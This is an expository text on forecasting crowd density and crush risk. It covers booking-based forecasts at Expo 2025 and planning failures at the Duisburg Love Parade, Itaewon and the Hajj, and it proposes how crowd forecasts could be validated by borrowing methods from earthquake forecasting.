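The closest thing to a pre-event forecast of crowd numbers is based on bookings. Expo 2025, a world exposition in Osaka, Japan, ran for six months and had about 29 million visits, with more than 228,000 on the busiest day. Visitors generally had to book a date, a time slot and a gate, and could change the booking several times. *Place with Intention* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these bookings to forecast how many people would enter in each of 14 hours on the coming days.

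Their model is a Transformer that takes recent hourly entry counts and current bookings for the days ahead. Its forecast for each hour combines a baseline with the number of bookings, smoothed over neighbouring hours and multiplied by a weight. The model learns the weight for each hour, so it can rely less on bookings when they tend to be unreliable. The researchers left out weather and advertising because visitors already respond to both by changing their bookings.

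From May to August, the correlation between attendance and the bookings made up to ten days earlier stayed above 0.90. The previous day's attendance was a much weaker predictor. At a correlation of 0.90, a forecast from bookings alone would still typically miss by 44 per cent of the normal variation between days. If attendance usually varies by 30,000 from day to day, that is an error of about 13,000 people. Correlation also doesn't measure consistent errors, so it would be perfect even if a fifth of the people who booked stayed away every day.

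Forecasting the two gates separately was consistently more accurate than forecasting the total, especially for the nearer days. This is useful for safety planning because queues form at individual gates, and a correct total is little help if everyone arrives at the same gate.

Conditions at the Expo were unusually good for forecasting. The model could learn from one day to predict the next, which is impossible for a festival that lasts one night. Nearly all the visitors had also booked, whereas the crowds on the Bund, in Itaewon and at the pandal in Chorbagan came without tickets.

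Public transport offers other early data for events in a city. *Public Transit for Special Events* (2021), a study for the transit authority in Atlanta, predicts attendance from stadium ticket sales, then uses past fare records to predict how many of those people will come by train. It also uses past events to estimate when passengers will reach the stations near the stadium, which gives the kind of arrival curve that crowd simulations need. A model in *Forecasting of the Montreal Subway Smart Card Entry Logs with Event Data* (2020) uses a calendar of events available a year ahead. It needs data from earlier events at a station, so it cannot account for the first event in a new place.

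Language models can now make a rough attendance estimate even without past records. In *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience*, Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) wanted to prepare mobile phone networks for crowds. They gave language models the name and venue of 12 real events and whether they had sold out, and asked for the attendance. For large events, nearly all estimates were within 20 per cent of the actual figure, but the models overestimated attendance at events that had not sold out. The answers may have leaked here too, because the models' training data may include attendance figures published after the events, in which case the estimates are partly recall.

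The festival gate described earlier passes 24,000 people an hour when 30,000 are expected, so a 20 per cent forecasting error is the difference between no queue and six people per square metre within an hour.

Chatzimiltis and colleagues also show why such forecasts are still useful. They prove that if extra network capacity takes time to start up, a large enough surge will cause a backlog under any rule that responds only after the surge begins. The same problem arises with reserve stewards who need 20 minutes to reach a gate. With even a rough forecast, an organiser can send them before the crowd arrives.

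### How an average hides the peak

Developers usually report one average error over all hours and zones, but crushes happen in the few hours and places where the crowd is densest. The table gives an invented example of a zone open for 14 hours, with densities in people per square metre.

| | 13 quiet hours | Busiest hour | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real density | 1 | 6 | |
| Forecast A | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
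| Forecast B | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Forecast A has the smaller average error, so a developer choosing by that measure would pick it even though it misses the only dangerous hour. The counting tests show the opposite effect because they included many very large crowds. Pictures with more than 1,000 people made up 9 per cent of the test but about half of the basic *CrowdCue* model's total error. On pictures with up to 200 people, the same model's average error was only 14. The same counter can therefore have a low or high average error, depending on how many dense scenes the test contains.

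The same problem can enter during training. Yang and colleagues trained the Expo model to minimise the average absolute error of its hourly numbers, which is achieved by forecasting the median, the value that the real number is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Suppose a zone has a 70 per cent chance of reaching three people per square metre and a 30 per cent chance of reaching six. The best forecast by this measure is three, which gives no indication that six is possible. That is acceptable when forecasting attendance to staff canteens. For safety, a model should instead give the chance of passing a stated density, and the test should check whether events given a 30 per cent chance pass it about 30 per cent of the time.

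### From a density forecast to the risk of a crush

Zhou and colleagues call high density a necessary but not sufficient condition for a crush. The chance of a crush caused by crowding at a gate is the chance that the crowd gets dangerously dense, multiplied by the chance that a crowd that dense ends in a crush. Forecasts of crowd numbers can give the first chance, but nobody has measured the second for events in general. The second is certainly well below one, as the safe opening ceremonies in Pamplona show. Cameras might narrow that estimate on the day of an event, for instance by detecting oscillations like those seen in Pamplona.

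A planner can still compare two plans without knowing how likely a dense crowd is to end in a crush. Suppose the forecast for the festival gate is 30,000 arrivals an hour, and past forecasts were typically off by about 10 per cent. Density passes four people per square metre in the first hour if more than 32,000 people arrive, which has about a 25 per cent chance of happening. A wider gate that passes 28,000 an hour would raise that threshold to 36,000 arrivals and reduce the chance to about 2 per cent. If a dense crowd is equally likely to end in a crush under both plans, the wider gate makes a crush from this cause about a tenth as likely.

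A low forecast is weaker evidence that an event is safe. It is usually an average over a zone, which can hide a dense spot like the one near the fountain in Lyon. It also relies on people moving as they did in the records. A forecast for Chorbagan could have correctly predicted the number of visitors that evening and still missed the danger at the narrow exit once the rain began.

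## Forecasts made before real events, and what followed

Sixteen days before the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, the organiser, Lopavent, gave the city a detailed forecast of the crowd. Another company was about to simulate how people would leave the site, and the city had hired a physics professor to check the plans. What planners expected is better documented here than for most crowd disasters.

Much of that record comes from the city's account of its own actions, *Sachverhaltsbericht zum Verwaltungshandeln der Stadt anlässlich der Loveparade* (2010), completed less than six weeks after the deaths. The city had approved the event and prosecutors were already investigating, so its judgements need checking against other sources. The minutes and letters it quotes are more reliable, because their writers did not yet know the outcome.

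### How a tunnel became the only entrance

The Love Parade moved to the Ruhr region in 2007, and crowds jammed at the stations in Essen and Dortmund. The 2009 event, planned for Bochum, was cancelled because of safety concerns, according to *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012). Nobody can know whether acting on that warning prevented a crush.

In October 2009 the Duisburg planners also took the station jams into account, so they ruled out an entrance beside the main station and decided to lead visitors on a long walk round to the south. The site was a disused freight yard between railway tracks and a motorway. The route kept the crowd away from the station, but all visitors would have to enter through one road tunnel. They would come in from both ends, meet in the middle and walk up a ramp 26 metres wide, and most would leave the same way. A narrower second ramp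 was an extra exit.

On 2 March 2010 city officials calculated that the site could hold 180,000 people, based on a limit of two people per square metre and the organiser's figure of 90,000 square metres. Even on a low estimate of 500,000 to 600,000 visitors over the day, they expected about 300,000 between 5 and 10 p.m., which would leave 120,000 in the streets outside. They wrote that this problem was "not solvable" and noted that staff who approved the event might face criminal charges. Using only simple arithmetic, the officials had correctly identified entry to the site as the difficulty early on.

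The organiser then offered more space. By June the area had grown to 110,000 square metres, enough for 220,000 people, but the building office also found too little exit width. The rules required 1.2 metres for every 600 people, or 440 metres in total, and the plans showed 154.8, enough for about 77,000 people. The rule is based on everyone getting out in six minutes. At the same rate of flow, 220,000 people would have needed about 17 minutes.

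At a meeting on 18 June the organiser said that 440 metres of exit width was impossible. Rabe, the city's head of security and legal affairs, replied that the mayor wanted the event, so a solution had to be found. Jürgen Dressler, the head of urban development, wrote on the minutes that he refused to take responsibility. A week later the organiser's fire-safety consultant suggested using a computer simulation to justify the narrower exits. The building office agreed, on condition that a negative result would rule out a permit.

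The warning led to a new calculation, paid for by the applicant, that had to come out positive within weeks if the event was to go ahead. The city nevertheless presents this as an example of how it took up concerns and resolved them. The permit followed on 23 July, the day before the event, and allowed 250,000 people at once, 30,000 more than the building office's figure in June.

### What the simulation covered

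The company TraffGo HT delivered its analysis on 13 July and added supplements on 16 and 20 July. It concluded that people could leave the site in adequate time despite the narrower exits. One case had all 250,000 visitors leaving through the tunnel at the end of the event, when nearly everyone would be walking in the same direction.

The analysis also covered the tunnel, where streams from the two sides of the station would meet. It called the situation there "uncritical", assuming that everybody kept walking steadily, which stewards would have to ensure. It left out a possible crossing stream because stewards could prevent it. These were scenario calculations, and a simulation in which everyone keeps walking cannot show what happens when the crowd on the ramp stops. According to Helbing and Mukerji, the study did not analyse normal arrivals and departures in detail.

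One piece of TraffGo's advice looks good in hindsight. The company wrote that if crowding developed, the organisers might have to limit the inflow, but should divert people rather than stop them. On the day, police formed a line across the ramp and stopped people there.

The outside expert was Michael Schreckenberg, a professor of transport physics at the University of Duisburg-Essen. On 12 July he rated the plan for the access routes "good" and raised no objection to the single entrance and exit, according to minutes whose accuracy he confirmed. He also recommended relief areas for places where pressure built up and constant loudspeaker announcements. Four days later he wrote that the simulation's results were realistic for the scenarios described, but that people might behave differently. He agreed that the site could be evacuated at an acceptable risk, but said that the tunnel entrance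 in any case needed closer examination.

That last remark identified the right place eight days before the event, but it was easy to overlook because it was a reservation in an email that otherwise supported the permit. Schreckenberg may also not have been fully independent of the method he was checking. In a report on a different project, TraffGo describes its simulation program PedGo as based on research from his own university chair. It is unclear whether the company used PedGo in Duisburg, and the link does not show that he was lenient, but a reviewer without that link might have asked different questions.

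The other preparations also relied mainly on people to manage the entrance. In June, the safety working group marked the item "no stagnation in the tunnel" as done because the organiser's plan provided for closing the entrance gates if the site became too full. On 8 July, the authorities worked through 15 emergency scenarios, including four bomb threats and three cases of overcrowding on the site, along the approach routes or at the station. None of the 15 specifically covered a jam on the ramp.

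### Would a hand calculation have shown it?

The organiser's forecast gave arrivals and departures by the hour. Keith Still, a British crowd scientist whom the prosecutors later commissioned, compared the figures for the busiest hour with a safe flow of 82 people a minute for each metre of width. The table extends his calculation to the other three hours.

| Hour | Arriving | Leaving | Total | Ramp width needed |
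|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 p.m. | 55,000 | 10,000 | 65,000 | 13.2 m |
| 3–4 p.m. | 55,000 | 50,000 | 105,000 | 21.3 m |
| 4–5 p.m. | 55,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 | 20.3 m |
| 5–6 p.m. | 90,000 | 55,000 | 145,000 | 29.5 m |

Two triangular fences had narrowed the ramp to 10.59 metres, a width that by Still's method can carry 52,103 people an hour. The forecast flow exceeded that in every hour. According to press accounts of his report summarised by the Belgian broadcaster BRF, Still wrote that those responsible had not even added up the expected streams of people.

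The case is less clear, though, for an organiser planning in June, who could have defended the ramp on paper. The maps apparently didn't show the fences, and without the fences the ramp could take about 128,000 people an hour, enough for every hour but the last. Even in that hour, the main ramp would have had enough capacity if everyone leaving had used the second one.

The planned capacity of the entrance gates was harder to defend. Dieter Wehe, the state's senior police inspector, told a parliamentary committee that the plans gave each of the two gates a capacity of 30,000 people an hour (Wehe (2010), in *Unglück bei der Loveparade am 24.07.2010*). The police were an interested party, but this figure describes the plans and does not assign blame. Together the gates could admit 60,000 people an hour, and the organiser expected 90,000 between 5 and 6 p.m. That would leave 30,000 people outside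 after an hour, enough to cover a football pitch at four people per square metre. Fences and side ramps do not change this result. The calculation is the same as for the invented festival gate at the start of this subject, and both numbers were available before the event.

Jürgen Gerlach, a professor of traffic planning and the later court expert, reached a similar conclusion with far more material. He had more than 60,000 pages of case files and nearly 1,000 hours of video, and his report for the court ran to 3,800 pages. His public summary, *Fachliche Aufbereitung von Ursachen der tragischen Ereignisse bei der Loveparade Duisburg 2010* (2021), lists among the causes undersized entrance gates and an undersized area at the top of the ramp, whose capacity nobody had properly calculated. Gerlach and Seyfried write in *Lessons learned and consequences from the Love Parade Disaster Duisburg 2010*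 that all three places were far too narrow and that planners should have expected congestion at each of them.

In an article for the University of Wuppertal's *Sicherheit bei (Groß-)Veranstaltungen*, Gerlach's department explains that applying the standard German manual for sizing roads and footpaths, which civil engineering students learn to use, would have shown that the entrance system was unsuitable. But the manual covers public roads, not event sites, and Germany had rules for emergency exits but no equivalent for entrances. The officials spent June arguing about the 440 metres that the law required, and nobody brought in an expert on the capacity of the entrance.

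The city and the police disagree about who saw the danger. Wehe said that the police had raised concerns about the tunnel and ramp in March, and that the city had then moved the approval process to a group that did not include the police. The city points to a meeting on 15 July, attended by the police, where Rabe asked for any remaining concerns and got no answer. Both accounts may be accurate, since officers who had lost the argument in March could well have kept quiet in July.

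### A smaller crowd than forecast

Before the event and on the day, the media reported more than a million visitors. The organiser forecast 485,000 over the whole day: 335,000 people using public transport, 100,000 locals and 50,000 coming by other means, mostly by car. It expected a peak of 235,000 on the site at once, between 5 and 8 p.m. The organiser asked the city to keep these numbers strictly confidential because publishing them could do the event's image "immense damage". The public figure was useful as advertising, but anyone who planned from it would have prepared for twice the crowd the organiser expected.

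Even the confidential forecast was too high. The city states that the site never held more than 200,000 people, but nobody counted them. Observers estimated how full each area was as a percentage, and the city multiplied the highest value, about 80 per cent, by the limit of 250,000. However, Helbing and Mukerji cite independent estimates from surveillance video that put the flows 30 to 50 per cent below the forecast and imply a maximum of about 175,000. Dirk Oberhagemann, of a German fire-protection association, filmed the stream from the station's main exit and estimated about 11,000 people an hour. In *Analyse der Besucherzahlen und der Ereignisse auf der Rampe zum Veranstaltungsgelände* (2010), he assumed a similar stream on the other side, which gives a total close to the railway's figure of around 20,000 an hour.

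The forecast overestimated attendance and the site stayed within its limit, but 21 people died in a crush on the way in. The limit, which the city and the organiser had negotiated for months, applied to the site as a whole. With 200,000 people on 110,000 square metres, the average density would have been 1.8 people per square metre, which is comfortable for a festival.

The hand calculation also looks less impressive against these numbers. Between 3 and 3:40 p.m., at most 750 people a minute came in and 250 went out. Even if both peaks coincided, the total flow would have been 60,000 people an hour, compared with a forecast of 105,000. The ramp's narrowest point could almost have handled that many, and no serious queue formed there until police began controlling the flow at 4:02 p.m. The first queues formed at the top of the ramp, where visitors met the slowly circling music trucks. The organiser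 had expected the trucks to draw people along, helped by stewards called "pushers", but there were too few pushers and the trucks slowed down or stopped.

The fatal crowding occurred at the bottom of the ramp. At about 3:50 p.m. police lines began closing off the tunnel and then the ramp. The lines in the tunnel gave way at 4:14 and 4:21 while the one on the ramp still held, and people pressed in from both sides. Visitors saw others escaping up a narrow staircase, a lighting mast and a container, and pushed towards them. According to Gerlach and Seyfried, many at first simply did not want to miss the event and realised only later that their lives were in danger.

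A hand calculation could therefore have given a planner good reason in June to reject the site, but it could not have predicted that the crush would involve the staircase and police lines, or when it would happen. The calculation was also right partly for the wrong reason, because it showed the ramp to be inadequate for flows that never occurred. Nobody has counted how many festivals fail the same calculation and end safely, so its precision is unknown.

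### What the monitoring missed

On the day itself, the city, the police and the organiser also had observers report every hour how full the station, the approach routes and the site were. Staff combined the percentages in a spreadsheet. On this scale, 100 per cent meant a crowd that could still move and in which emergency crews could still work. The site never reached that level, so by this measure it was never too full. At 5:15 p.m., 13 minutes after the first reports of victims on the ramp, staff in the city's operations room were still calling the Love Parade a great success.

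Warnings from particular places did lead to action. The city started music along the routes at 2:15 p.m. to slow people down, and police set up an outer barrier at 2:58. At about 3:30 the organiser's crowd manager asked the police for help with the jam at the top of the ramp, and they jointly closed the gates and the ramp. But the stewards did not keep the gates closed, and from 4:31 they removed fence panels at the western gate, which let more people in just as the ramp was filling.

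Experts disagree about whether the Love Parade disaster could still have been prevented on the day. Landgericht Duisburg's *Loveparade-Strafverfahren eingestellt* (2020) lists measures that could still have prevented it or reduced its effects, such as stopping the trucks, closing the gates together or halting trains to the city. Gerlach and Seyfried read the expert report as showing that those in charge had few options left, if any. If they are right, only a warning weeks ahead would have been enough. The trial did not settle the question. The regional court ended it in May 2020 without a judgment, citing the defendants' comparatively minor individual guilt and the length of the proceedings. The court relied fully on Gerlach's written report, but according to Working With Crowds, he never gave the detailed presentation at which the parties could have questioned him.

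### Itaewon: the right crowd, the wrong danger

Officials in Seoul had a good idea of how many people would come but did not work out what that meant for the streets. Police expected about 100,000 people a day in Itaewon over the Halloween weekend of 2022, close to what officials later reported. On the night of the crush they sent 137 officers, largely to deal with drugs, sexual offences and other crime. The district office prepared for things like Covid-19, litter and food hygiene. South Korea's festival safety rules then applied to events with an organiser, and this one had none.

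An intelligence officer at the local police station warned in a report before the weekend that the crowds could lead to accidents. After the disaster, senior officers had the report deleted, and a court later convicted them for it. Like the officials' calculation in Duisburg, the warning changed nothing and came from someone who knew the place but had no crowd model.

A hand calculation would have been harder here because nobody had counted how many of the 100,000 visitors would choose this alley. It is 3.2 metres wide at its narrowest, so at 82 people a minute for each metre of width, it can safely pass about 260 people a minute, or 16,000 an hour, if they all walk the same way. The police could still have worked out that the alley would reach its limit if one visitor in six tried to use it within the same hour, even before allowing for the slope or for people going the other way. That is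 a good enough reason to post officers at both ends and make the alley one-way.

### The Hajj after 2006

The Hajj is the best example of authorities acting on forecasts year after year. After the crush of January 2006, Saudi Arabia demolished the old Jamarat Bridge and replaced it with a multi-storey one designed for about 300,000 pilgrims an hour. Planners used simulations and flow measurements to size the new bridge and its approaches, and gave groups of pilgrims fixed routes and time slots for the stoning ritual.

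The results at the bridge are encouraging. In the 13 pilgrimages from 1994 to January 2006, six had fatal crushes at or near the old bridge. The next nine passed without a major one. If the old rate had continued, nine safe years in a row would have had a chance of about 0.4 per cent:

(7/13)⁹ ≈ 0.004

The old rate is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the count starts and ends with a disaster, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck. It is evidence that the new building, one-way routes and timetable together made the bridge safer. It does not show how accurate the simulations were, because a building with that much spare capacity would have helped even if the forecasts had been poor.

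The crush of September 2015 happened elsewhere in Mina, among the tent camps at the junction of Streets 204 and 223, as pilgrims were on their way to the bridge. The redesigned area worked as its planners had promised, but two streams of people met in a street leading to it. As in Duisburg, the calculation for the main site could be correct even though the approach was dangerous.

The timetable was a kind of forecast, because each street had enough capacity only if groups left on schedule. The Saudi health minister blamed pilgrims who had ignored the schedule, while survivors and the Iranian government blamed closed roads and poor management. Saudi Arabia has not published a full account of its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether groups ignored the schedule or it was wrong. A simulation of the streets could have tested both possibilities in advance by having some groups leave an hour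 early.

### Systems in use

Most systems that governments have introduced since these disasters measure crowds that have already formed. South Korea's interior ministry now estimates density in busy districts from mobile phone signals and alerts local authorities when it gets too high. Seoul has added cameras that count people per square metre. Both would have been useful in Itaewon, where phone data showed an extraordinary crowd on the evening of the crush, but nobody was using the data to detect dangerous crowding. Phone signals only show which neighbourhood people are in, and the danger was in one alley, so the cameras should help more in a place like that.

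At the Kumbh Mela in 2025, organisers had about 2,700 cameras, several hundred of them connected to software that estimates crowd density and alerts a control room. The fatal crush happened on 29 January, the most crowded bathing day, whose date the organisers had known for months. The cameras may have worked as designed, since people were lying on the ground near the river when the crowd pushed over them, and a density alarm helps only if somebody can clear the space in time. Saudi authorities also use camera software to count and direct pilgrims at the Hajj.

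None of these systems seems to have a public record of how many alarms it raised, how many were false and which dangers it missed. A festival season without a crush could mean that the alarms worked or that no crush was about to happen. Officials who divert a crowd after an alarm also remove the evidence of whether the alarm was right. Only a log of every alarm, including those nobody acted on, would help tell these cases apart.

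Gerlach and Seyfried describe recommendations for planning events that Germany's road and transport research association published after the trial. Planners should forecast how many people will arrive, stay and leave in each interval, usually an hour, half an hour or 15 minutes, and check whether the site can handle those numbers. They should size footpaths for the busiest two minutes. In one example, 10,000 people arrive at a sporting event in one half-hour and 25,000 in the next. An entrance designed for the average, 17,500, would be too small for the second half-hour by 7,500 people. The Duisburg organiser's forecast had only hourly values, so even a planner who had added up the streams could have missed a peak like this.

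Following the recommendations would also have revealed the gap between 60,000 and 90,000 people at the gates, since they cover normal arrivals as well as emergencies. They are not law, but German courts tend to treat such documents as the recognised state of the art, so a planner who ignores them takes a legal risk. The recommendations include recording what happened and keeping the documents for later planners, who could then compare each event's forecast with the actual count.

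## What a convincing validation would consist of

Planners who keep their forecasts can check them against what happened, as earthquake researchers have done for years. Destructive earthquakes are too rare to show quickly whether a forecast works, so researchers test forecasts on smaller ones. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of scientists, ran 27 forecasting models for California between August 2007 and August 2018. Each forecast covered the 24 hours after midnight and used only earthquakes that had already happened. In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) compared the 51,625 forecasts with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above that followed, about one a week.

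Over the whole period, nearly all the models got the number of earthquakes statistically right, and about two thirds got the locations right. But every model forecast too few earthquakes for the days when four major sequences began. A crowd model could likewise do well over a season but badly on the most crowded evening, so a test should report results for the most crowded hours separately.

Crowd research seems to have nothing comparable. *A landscape of crowd-management support* (Wijermans, Conrado and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 237 papers and found that 223 of the models were still in development. The developers considered 166 of them tested, but for 53 of those the test was an informal comparison with reality, such as the modeller watching the simulation and finding it plausible. Another 16 tests measured only computing performance. The review is ten years old, but the newer studies described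 in earlier sections don't suggest that testing has improved much.

### State the claim and the lead time

Researchers can test a forecast that specifies a place, a period, a measurable outcome, a probability and a lead time, whereas a forecast of "elevated crowd risk" can hardly turn out wrong. A testable forecast issued on 1 September might give a 20 per cent chance that the crowd in front of the north gate will exceed six people per square metre, averaged over ten square metres, for at least five minutes on the evening of 17 October.

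Medicine already has a reporting standard for such details. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about any model that predicts illness, including how they defined the outcome and time horizon and how and when they measured every input. A study can follow the list and still be poor, because the standard covers what to disclose, not how to build or test a model.

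Collins and colleagues also write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and prefer to say that researchers evaluate one. Each use of a crowd model therefore needs its own test. Reliable warnings to stewards 20 minutes ahead would not show that a licensing office can trust the same program's forecast for next summer.

### Freeze the model and register the forecast

Before the test begins, the modeller should fix the software version, all settings, the number of runs and the alarm threshold. The first earthquake contest of this kind asked modellers to forecast Californian earthquakes from 2006 to 2011 using only data from before 2006. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), this practically removes the worry that modellers have fitted their models to the earthquakes they are meant to forecast.

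The validation must also test how much a forecast depends on the modeller. The two Pathfinder users in Paris got results a quarter apart for the same staircase, so the team should record who prepared each forecast. Ideally, two modellers would forecast each event separately so the team could compare their results.

The modeller then registers the forecast with a third party, such as a university or a safety regulator, before anyone arrives. Organisers may not want the forecast made public. The Love Parade's organiser, for example, asked the city to keep its attendance forecast confidential. The third party could therefore keep the file sealed until after the event and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Every registered forecast has to count in the results. Otherwise a software company could register 100 forecasts and advertise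 the five best.

CSEP keeps the original forecasts so that any scientist can rerun the tests with different methods, according to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024). *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes the Californian collection. Only two of 21 models matched the observed number of earthquakes under the simplest assumption about how that number varies by chance, but 20 did under an assumption that allows for earthquakes coming in clusters. Dangerous crowds also come in clusters, because one rainy evening affects every gate in a city. Researchers should therefore choose the statistical test in advance and keep the forecasts in case somebody finds a better test.

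### Use only what planners know beforehand

The registered forecast may use ticket sales, the site plan, past turnout and the weather forecast, but not the actual weather or attendance. After the event, the modeller should rerun the frozen model with the real arrivals to show how much of the error came from the arrival forecast.

Suppose the forecast for the invented queue described earlier assumes that 400 people arrive each minute and 320 get through the passage, but in fact 360 arrive and 300 get through.

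| | Arrivals per minute | People let through per minute | Density after 30 minutes (people per m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered forecast | 400 | 320 | 5 |
| Second run with counted arrivals | 360 | 320 | 3 |
| What happened | 360 | 300 | 4 |

The forecast density looks fairly accurate, at only one person per square metre too high, because two errors partly cancelled out. The arrival estimate raised the forecast by two, and the overestimated capacity lowered it by one. At the next event the two errors might add up instead, and comparing only the forecast and observed densities would not have revealed them.

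### Choose events that can prove the model wrong

The test should include events that had a crush, events that nearly had one and events that passed safely. Researchers should pick the safe events at random from a full list, such as a city's licensing register, because organisers who volunteer are probably more careful than most.

Choosing events purely at random would waste effort on quiet ones, so researchers can sample risky events more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Kolkata has about 3,500 pandals. Suppose a team films all 100 that the police consider risky and 170 of the other 3,400, chosen at random. It finds dangerous density at 20 of the risky pandals and 3 of the others. Each pandal in the random sample represents 20 of the 3,400, so the city has an estimated 20 + 3 × 20 = 80 dangerous pandals, or 2.3 per cent. Without the correction, the estimate would be 23 out of 270,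 or 8.5 per cent, and the model's flags would look far more precise than they are.

The team also needs to define a near miss before the season starts, or people may decide afterwards that whatever the model flagged was one. The definition could be any occasion when police close an entrance because of crowding, or when density stays above a set level for five minutes.

Past crushes can add a few cases if the original planning documents survive, as they do for the Love Parade in Duisburg. But a modeller who recognises the site will know the outcome, so the test's organisers could remove names and landmarks and mix these plans with those of festivals that ended safely. This would work better for small, little-known crushes than for the Love Parade, whose ramp many crowd researchers would recognise.

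Researchers must test the model on places that were not in its training data. He and colleagues trained their model for very dense crowds, discussed earlier, on 60 per cent of the frames from their Hajj and marathon footage and tested it on 20 per cent of the frames from the same footage. This is a reasonable way to check whether the model has captured how a particular crowd moves, but it cannot show how the model would perform at another pilgrimage site, let alone at a concert.

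Researchers testing a model for planning should leave whole venues, and then whole types of event, out of the training data and report the error at each venue separately. The Belgian medical model shows how large the difference in error can be. Under this test, 10,000 minutes of data from two festivals count as a sample of two festivals, even if the results table lists many more observations.

### Measure the crowd independently

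The team that measures the real crowd should not use the forecasting system, because the measurements and the forecast would then share the same mistakes. It needs cameras with a known scale on the ground, and people who count heads by hand in a sample of pictures. Zhao and colleagues checked automatic positions against frames labelled by hand in their study of the graduation ceremonies. The people who count should not know the forecast, because someone who expects six people per square metre may well count that many in a blurred picture.

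Researchers also have to report how accurate their measurements are. *Forecast verification*, an online guide maintained by weather forecasters, explains that forecasters usually ignore errors in the observations, which is safe only if those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. In dense crowds, the measurement errors are often not that small. With the undercounting described earlier, a density of six people per square metre could be measured as four, so a correct forecast of six would look wrong and a forecast of four would look perfect.

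### Score outcomes that happen often enough

Observing enough crushes to test a forecast would take too long, since seeing ten might require 100,000 events. The test therefore has to use more common outcomes that plausibly come before a crush.

| Outcome | What it adds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Peak local density | Directly comparable with a simulation | Leaves out how long it lasts |
| Time above a density threshold | Includes duration, which affects injury | Depends on where the threshold lies |
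| Queue length | Easy to measure from video or at gates | A long queue in open space may be harmless |
| Emergency calls about crowding | Show when people feel in danger | Depend on whether people call |
| Patients with crush injuries | Closest to deaths | Rare, and first-aiders may not record the cause |

Earthquake researchers do much the same when they test models on magnitude 3.95 earthquakes. But they have a long-established law that relates the number of small earthquakes to the number of large ones, and nobody has found such a law for crowds. At a ceremony in Pamplona each July, about 5,000 people spend roughly half an hour at an average density above four people per square metre, or 150,000 person-minutes a year. If earlier ceremonies were similar, a century of them adds up to 15 million person-minutes without a recorded serious injury, whereas a tiny fraction of that time can be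 enough to kill people in an enclosed alley.

Researchers could start to fill this gap by recording, at every measured event, the person-minutes spent above each density and the number of people treated for crush injuries. First-aid organisations that already register patients, such as the Belgian Red Cross, might only have to add one field to their forms. The results would probably differ between open squares and closed passages, and between standing and moving crowds. Until such figures exist, passing the test shows that a model can forecast dangerous crowding, but predicting deaths from that crowding still requires an assumption.

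### Score the forecasts

The Brier score is a common measure for forecasts given as probabilities. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance that density will exceed the limit scores 0.09 if it does not and 0.49 if it does.

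The invented results below cover 200 gates, 25 of which became dangerous.

| Forecast chance | Gates | Became dangerous | Share that became dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The Brier score for this table is 0.092. Since 12.5 per cent of gates become dangerous, a forecast that gave every gate a 12.5 per cent chance would score 0.109. The skill score is 1 − 0.092 ÷ 0.109, or 0.16, which means the model's error is 16 per cent lower than that of the uniform forecast.

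The last column of the table shows the forecasts' reliability, meaning how closely the stated chances match what happened. Reliability is good at 5 and 30 per cent. At 80 per cent the model seems overconfident, though ten gates are too few to be sure. It would take about 80 forecasts of 30 per cent to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often the forecast event happens. Collecting that many is feasible for crowded gates but not for crushes.

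Recall and precision depend on where the planner sets the alarm threshold. At 30 per cent, the model flags 50 gates, 19 of them correctly, so recall is 76 per cent and precision 38 per cent. At 80 per cent, precision rises to 50 per cent but recall falls to 20 per cent. A developer should report both figures for several thresholds and say which one it chose before the test.

The phrase "false alarm rate" can refer to two different figures. *Forecast verification* gives an invented year of forecasts in which a forecaster wrongly predicts rain on 38 days. That is 32 per cent of the 120 days with a rain forecast, but only 15 per cent of the 260 dry days. A software company can truthfully quote the smaller figure as its false alarm rate, and the gap between the two is much wider when dangerous events are rare.

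The Brier score is misleading for rare events, as accuracy is, because a forecaster who always gives a crush zero probability gets an almost perfect score. Comparing the forecasts with the base rate reveals the problem, because the skill score is then practically zero. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast-verification* reports that forecasters have argued since the 1880s about how to assess predictions of events such as tornadoes and avalanches, and still have no consensus. This is another reason to score forecasts of crowding first.

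The test's organisers should set a minimum lead time before the test. If stewards need 20 minutes to reach a gate, an alarm that sounds five minutes before the danger should count as a miss. The organisers can then report recall for each lead time. The same model might catch 8 of the 25 dangerous gates a month ahead, 15 the day before and 21 an hour before, and a licensing office would care only about the first number.

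Davidich and Köster, who simulated a railway station, argue that a warning system may slightly overestimate density but that any underestimate would make it unusable. Their simulation overestimated the peak in a three-minute comparison. The concern is sensible, but if the model contains a hidden safety margin, the planner may unknowingly add another. It is better for the model to give a probability with no margin added and for the planner to act even when that probability is low.

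### Require something to beat

A forecasting model's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple method. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) criticises most machine-learning studies in that field for comparing new networks with other networks and leaving out the strong statistical models that seismologists already use. It cites an earlier review that found no convincing evidence that neural networks beat simple empirical laws. Testing in crowd research has been even less demanding, since the developers of several systems described earlier reported no comparison with a simple method.

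A crowd model should have to beat a hand calculation based on gate widths and expected arrivals, repeated for a range of possible attendances to give a probability. It should also beat last year's figures for the same gate, adjusted for ticket sales, or the average for similar events if the site is new.

The last comparison is with a person who knows the place, such as a local police officer, who writes down a probability without having seen the model's output. At Duisburg and in Itaewon, people without a crowd model gave warnings that later looked justified, but nobody knows how many similar warnings were not followed by a crush. A register would also show how often that happens.

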